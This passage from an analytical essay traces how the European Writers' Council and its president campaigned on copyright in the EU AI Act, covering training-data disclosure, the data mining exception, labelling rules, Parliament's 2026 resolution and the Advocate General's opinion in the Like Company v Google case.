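If she finds nothing, she still can't rule out that the company used her book. If she finds her title in a named collection, she has good evidence, but she would still have to show that her novel was in the part the company used, because a company that used only part of a collection has to describe only its general approach to choosing that part. She would also have to show that she has not signed the relevant right over to her publisher. The company would probably rely on the data mining exception, and she would answer that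 the copy was pirated or that someone had validly opted out. She would also have to address where the copying took place.

The Commission points rightholders to Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property, which lets a court order a party to disclose information. This generally requires infringement proceedings and a justified request, so rightholders need some evidence before they can obtain more through a court.

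### Article 4 and the labels

In November 2023 the coalition of 13 federations asked that the Act not mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, but Article 53(1)(c) cites it by number. The citation was already in a compromise text that POLITICO published on 6 December, less than two weeks after the coalition's statement.

Kluwer Copyright Blog argued that the citation should settle whether the data mining exception covers AI training. Recital 105 also suggests that it does, since it requires providers to get permission for mining where a rightholder has opted out, which implies that they don't otherwise need it.

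But *Recital 105* also gives the writers room to argue that the data mining exception does not cover all of AI training. It connects data mining with the "retrieval and analysis" of content, which describes the collection and preparation of data better than everything that happens in training. It also repeats that any use of a protected work needs permission unless an exception applies. The European Copyright Society wrote its opinion after the Act was finished and still considered the scope of the exception an open question that urgently needed an answer. Citing the exception does not settle how much of the training process it covers or whether generative AI passes the three-step test.

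The writers did somewhat better on labelling. Under the final rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, unless the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. This applies from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

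The rules on disclosure to the public are narrower. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose it, though in an evidently artistic or fictional work the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. An audiobook read in a real narrator's cloned voice may well fall under this rule. For text, the duty covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher can therefore sell a machine-written romance without telling readers.

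Article 50 leaves out one clause that the EWC had attacked in July 2023, the general exemption for freedom of expression and the arts.

### Demands and results

The demands in this table come from different statements in 2023, and not every group made all of them.

| Demand | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the works used | A public summary of sources, with no list of works | Partly met |
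| Proof of lawful use | A copyright policy and a description of safeguards, but no proof for individual works | Not met |
| Consent before use | The data mining exception and its opt-out remain | Not met |
| Payment | No payment scheme; licences remain a matter for negotiation | Not met |
| Shutdown of models built on pirated books | No such rule; the Commission can have a model withdrawn for breaches of the Act, not for copyright infringement as such | Not met |
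| No mention of Article 4 | Article 53(1)(c) cites Article 4(3) | Not met |
| Labels without exceptions | Machine-readable marks on most AI output; visible disclosure for deep fakes and some texts | Partly met |

Consent and payment would have required new copyright law, so it is fairer to judge the lobbying by whether it secured a list of works and proof of lawful use. The EWC asked Parliament to write both into the disclosure clause, and Parliament could have done so.

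### How much influence did the EWC have?

Parliament adopted its disclosure clause about seven weeks after the EWC's statement of April 2023, which is consistent with the writers' campaign having worked. João Pedro Quintais, writing for Wolters Kluwer while Parliament was still considering the clause, described it as a response to increasing calls for transparency, but he did not single out the EWC.

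Other groups had a similar claim. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German alliance whose Berlin conference George reported on that November, spoke for 44 organisations and about 140,000 authors and performers. It demanded information on the origin, extent and legality of training data. In June its managing director, Katharina Uppenbrink, wrote that the alliance's work had partly influenced European policy. She was assessing her own organisation's work and did not say which policy she meant. The alliance's magazine also carried the slogan "no human right for AI products" a month before the EWC published its own version. The two organisations evidently shared arguments, which makes it harder still to credit either with a particular result.

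The most direct evidence about the European Writers' Council (EWC) is of its lobbying rather than its influence. The EWC says it sent its July amendments to the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, the "shadow rapporteurs" who followed it for the other political groups, and several more MEPs. Parliament had already adopted the disclosure clause, so these amendments can't explain it. Article 53 contains neither of the changes to the clause that the EWC sought in its July statement.

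In November the EWC and its allies made a smaller demand, that the governments not replace binding rules with self-regulation. They got this, as did Parliament's negotiators, who had held out for it and had the votes to block a deal.

On the points still open that autumn, the final text is closer to what Creative Commons and Communia requested in October. It covers all training data, requires no item-by-item list and leaves the data mining exceptions in place. The two groups got less than they wanted for open-source developers.

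## How George and the Council judged the result

On 25 April 2024, six weeks after Parliament approved the final text, the European Writers' Council (EWC) and 12 other federations of authors and performers welcomed the AI Act as "a first step in the right direction" in their *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* (2024). They thanked Parliament for defending the copyright duties during the negotiations. But they expected the Act to be only "a temporary fix for a much larger problem" unless the EU also wrote consent, payment and transparency into its existing law.

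### The joint statements of 2024

The federations had tried in November 2023 to keep Article 4 of the Copyright Directive out of the Act, but the final text cited it. The April signatories therefore argued that the citation changed nothing. They wrote that Article 53 refers to the data mining exception but "does not effectively extend" it to generative AI. They added that EU law requires a narrow reading of copyright exceptions and that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on this one. A broad reading, they argued, would present creators with a "fait accompli" and excuse years of copying without permission.

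George and the Council were right that a cross-reference in the Act does not amend the directive. But they also held that the directive's exception does not cover AI developers' main use of books, and they did not explain why the Act would then require developers to respect opt-outs from it.

In the April statement, the federations also complained about publishers and producers, which hold authors' rights under contracts written without AI in mind. A publisher could decide alone whether to opt out or sell a licence. The federations wanted authors to keep the right to refuse AI uses even after transferring their rights, and to have a say in how the opt-out works technically.

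The same 13 federations wrote to the newly elected MEPs on 23 July and to two new members of the Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Glenn Micallef, on 4 December. Much of the wording was the same in both letters. In the July letter, which is included in the European Writers' Council's *Joint Statement to Ursula von der Leyen* (2024), the federations accused AI companies of stretching the exception to suit themselves. In the December letter, the European Writers' Council's *Joint Statement* (2024), they instead accused the Commission of stretching it retrospectively and without democratic oversight.

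In April they asked the EU to clarify the terms of the exception's "possible extension" to generative AI. In July and December they dropped the word "possible". This small change worked against them because it made the extension sound already decided.

The December letter also dealt with trade secrets, because the AI Office was then drafting its template for the training-data summary. The federations argued that companies could keep their methods confidential, but not their use of works taken without permission: "A recipe may remain secret but that does not justify stealing the ingredients." They also wanted payment for AI output, as long as the payment scheme did not encourage replacing human work.

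### George's two complaints

The federations signed these statements as organisations, and George's name is on none of them. She gave her own view to Jennifer Rankin, the Guardian's Brussels correspondent, for an article of 19 February 2025. The European Writers' Council's *EWC, ESCA, CEATL and EU MEPs slammed AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) includes the passage.

George's first complaint was about the 2019 directive, whose data mining exception she called "devastating". She said copyright exceptions were meant to balance authors' interests against the public's, for example by letting schools photocopy texts. With exceptions for commercial AI, she said, "business interest will be served for the first time", and she called this a perverted way to bend authors' rights for the benefit of a few companies.

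Article 4 is not reserved for a few companies, but AI developers are the ones copying books by the million, so George had a point about who gains most. Her complaint also depends on the exception covering AI training. If it doesn't, as the EWC maintains, the companies are breaking the law and the legislators have given them nothing.

Her second complaint was that the Act lacked instruments to enforce authors' rights, which she called "the scandal in the construction of the AI Act". She said this six months before the first providers had to publish a summary. She could search the few collections whose contents were known, such as Books3, but otherwise had no way of finding out whether anyone had used her books to train an AI system. She had no right to an answer from any company, and the Act did not later give her that right.

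Only new legislation could remove or narrow the exception, but the template and the Code of Practice were still in draft, and the Commission could have made them more useful to authors without changing any law. Other rightholders were pressing for that too. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that a coalition of journalists, publishers and the film and music industries attacked the latest draft of the Code in March 2025, saying it would not make AI companies respect either the Act or EU copyright law.

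### The speech to the legal affairs committee

On 4 June 2025 George presented the EWC's official position at a workshop on generative AI held by Parliament's legal affairs committee. By then the EWC had 53 member organisations and claimed to represent 250,000 writers. Its members had just passed a resolution in Oslo. The full speech is in the European Writers' Council's *EWC at the Workshop Generative AI and Copyright* (2025).

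She asked for "full information about every title used", payment for past use, and application of the Act and its Code of Practice without "stop clocks" (pauses or postponements). She said developers had illegally used 7.5 million books and 81 million scientific papers through the piracy site Library Genesis. In September 2023 she and Hansen had counted 190,000 titles as proven. In the speech, she gave no source for the new figure and did not say whether it included everything on the site or only what developers had demonstrably copied.

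George also told the committee not to impose a compulsory licence, which would let companies use a work for a set fee whether or not the author agreed. Such a licence would probably pay more authors than individual deals would, since few developers will negotiate over a novel that sold 800 copies. The EWC rejected it because authors could no longer refuse. George said the writers' foremost position was to say no to "the sell-out of a lifetime work".

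She asked the EU to "revamp" the exception because it did not cover generative AI at all. This was the same double argument as in July 2023. She cited Nicola Lucchi, the law professor who had presented his study for the committee at the workshop.

### The charge of betrayal

In July 2025, when the final Code and the template came out, the EWC joined human and civil rights organisations in asking Virkkunen to restore public transparency to the Code, according to the EWC's *Code of Practice*. On 30 July it signed a much angrier statement with 39 other organisations.

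In the European Writers' Council's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025), the 40 organisations denied that the Code struck a fair balance or that the template would deliver "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training. They complained that the Commission had largely ignored the people the copyright duties were meant to help. They wanted the Commission to revise the whole package, and they asked Parliament and the member states to challenge how it had been drawn up.

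The signatories now included book publishers, record companies and film producers. Some of them were the contractual partners the authors had complained about in April 2024, so the statement does not mention an author's right to refuse a use that a publisher has licensed.

"Betrayal" fairly describes part of the outcome. The organisations quoted recital 107's aim of helping rightholders to enforce their rights, an aim the template serves poorly. But they left out the limits that Parliament and the Council had agreed to in the same recital. The Commission could have set a lower threshold for naming datasets, but Parliament and the Council had already decided not to require a list of titles.

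The think tank Bruegel judged the package by its effect on economic growth. In September 2025 it described the Code's copyright rules as tweaks that would keep AI growing for now but create new problems.

### Parliament's resolution of March 2026

Parliament took up many of the writers' demands on 10 March 2026. By 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that Axel Voss had drafted for the legal affairs committee. The European Writers’ Council's *When ART rules* (2026) welcomed it as a landmark and picked out several points:

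- a formal clarification of how far the data mining exception extends;
- disclosure of individual titles, through the template;
- a "presumption of use", which would leave it to the company to show that it had not used a work;
- licences that remain voluntary for authors;
- EU copyright law for every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the company trained it.

A presumption of use would help the novelist with the pirated thriller more than any other item on the list, because she can hardly prove that her book was in a private collection that only the company can check. The last item would address copies made in California, a problem that Article 53 does not resolve.

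The resolution is non-binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation that would put it into effect. The EWC took the vote as proof that "the EU stands for the protection" of creative works, but one institution's position doesn't prove that. In the same press release, the EWC called on the Commission and the Council to act.

Communia, which had opposed an item-by-item list in 2023, was disappointed. Its *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) acknowledged that the committee had improved many parts of the text, but found the result incoherent, without "a clear path forward", and objected in particular to the provisions on press publishers and media content. Industry representatives warned that stricter safeguards could put crippling burdens on European technology companies and make them less competitive, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm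 over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026). The governments of Germany, France and Italy had made much the same argument against binding rules in November 2023.

### Delay, payment and consent

The EWC's next statement on the Act, *The importance of acting quick; but for who?* (12 May 2026), concerned the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The EWC accused the EU of favouring non-European technology companies and of failing to consult everyone affected. It supported the package's ban on "nudifiers", programs that generate fake nude images of real people. It also accepted that tools for marking and detecting AI text were still limited, but wanted money for research on them instead of a delay.

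The EWC claimed that parts of the package would perpetuate copyright violations. The EWC didn't show how, and the package did not change the dates for the two copyright duties. Writers had a more direct interest in the short delay to the requirement for machine-readable marks on AI output.

George went further in her interview with Tsimitakis, published on 5 June 2026. "Our 'no' is ignored," she said of the opt-out, which she considered technically unworkable. Writers wanted companies to ask them first and to treat only a "yes" as consent. In 2023 the EWC had asked for clarification and reform of the data mining exceptions. By the time of the interview, it was calling on the Commission to replace them with voluntary licensing controlled by authors.

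Removing both exceptions would also end the exception for research, so a university linguist studying ten thousand novels would need permission for each one still in copyright. The writers' case against AI companies does not require ending the research exception, since those companies rely on Article 4.

Creative Commons, which in 2023 wanted to keep the exceptions, now agrees with George about the state of the opt-out. Its *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for a Commission consultation that October, lists the lack of an agreed standard and developers' disregard for existing tools such as robots.txt among the main problems. It proposes a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. These would make opting out easier, but authors who did nothing would still be treated as having consented.

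George also put a price on consent. She told Tsimitakis that a company should pay at least for the author's working hours, and proposed a minimum of 60,000 per book, without naming a currency. At that rate, the 190,000 titles of 2023 would cost more than 11 billion, and the 7.5 million books she mentioned in her speech would cost 450 billion. She had warned in the speech that any licence "would exceed five digits", which literally means at least 100,000. No developer is likely to license books in bulk at such prices, so they make more sense as a claim for damages or a way to refuse.

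George wanted compensation for two further kinds of harm. The first was to the market, where machine-made books crowd out those written by people and translators lose work. The second was to society, because, she argued, the state will eventually have to support translators who lose their income and stop paying into pension schemes.

George told Tsimitakis that AI developers had been using writers' work for 30 years, and mentioned ELIZA as an early example of the technology. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, followed hand-written rules and did not learn from books, so it does not support her claim.

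The EWC has since demanded a "Nutri-Score" for the whole AI value chain, from input to output, named after the letter grade on packaged food in several European countries. This combines the two demands the writers began with in 2023, labels on AI output and disclosure of what went into the model.

### Does training fall outside the exception?

Most of these demands depend in part on the EWC's claim that the data mining exception does not cover the training of generative AI. In their December 2024 letter, the 13 federations cited a study by the lawyer Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober, who concluded that training a generative model is not text and data mining. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German authors' alliance, commissioned the study and has an interest in the question, which is a reason to read the study alongside its critics.

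One reply came from Text+, a German consortium that provides language and text data for research and so has an interest in a broad exception. Its paper *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope of* responds to a study that argues, from the technical details of training, that the exception cannot apply. Text+ found this unconvincing because, in its view, the exception's scope depends on the legislators' intention rather than the engineering. It conceded that they may not have foreseen language models in 2019, but argued that they had deliberately chosen a broad definition so that it would last, and had shown in Article 53 of the AI Act that they considered AI training included.

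This argument is good on the definition but weaker on the Act. The Act only shows what legislators thought in 2024, and even that is less clear than Text+ suggests, because two years later Parliament asked for the scope of the exception to be clarified. George's own argument from intention has a similar weakness, since legislators who write a broad definition usually expect it to cover things they haven't thought of.

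The writers' other argument rests on the three-step test. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* examines the theory that "market dilution", in which AI output floods the market and reduces demand for human work, is enough to fail the test. It warns authors against relying on this theory. If they won, developers could turn to open-access material instead of paying for licences. Novelists would then presumably face the same competition and still receive no payment.

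The exception itself also has limits. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the exceptions do not permit all unlicensed AI development, regardless of how one views the three-step test. The most useful limit for book authors is the requirement of lawful access, because it excludes pirated copies.

The Court of Justice got its first case on generative AI in April 2025. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news and other websites, had sued Google, claiming that it had trained the language models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

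Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) focused on the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat an article's facts, but Szpunar thought Google might infringe press publishers' rights if Gemini retrieved the article and reused its wording so recognisably that nobody needed to read the original.

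The opinion went against the writers on training. Szpunar advised the judges to reject both questions as hypothetical, because no evidence showed that Google had trained the models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still answered them, concluding that the data mining exception generally allows developers to use protected works to train a language model (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

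Szpunar also applied the three-step test one step at a time. The headings in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) show that he found training to be a special case that did not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightholders. The EWC had argued the opposite on the last two points since July 2023. Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

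His opinion is the most authoritative statement so far on the EWC's main legal claim, and it makes that claim considerably harder to defend. It does not bind the judges, and it does not help a company that trained on pirated books or ignored an opt-out.

The judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow Szpunar's advice, they will decide only the questions about the chatbot's answers, and the writers will have to wait for another case to get a binding ruling on training.
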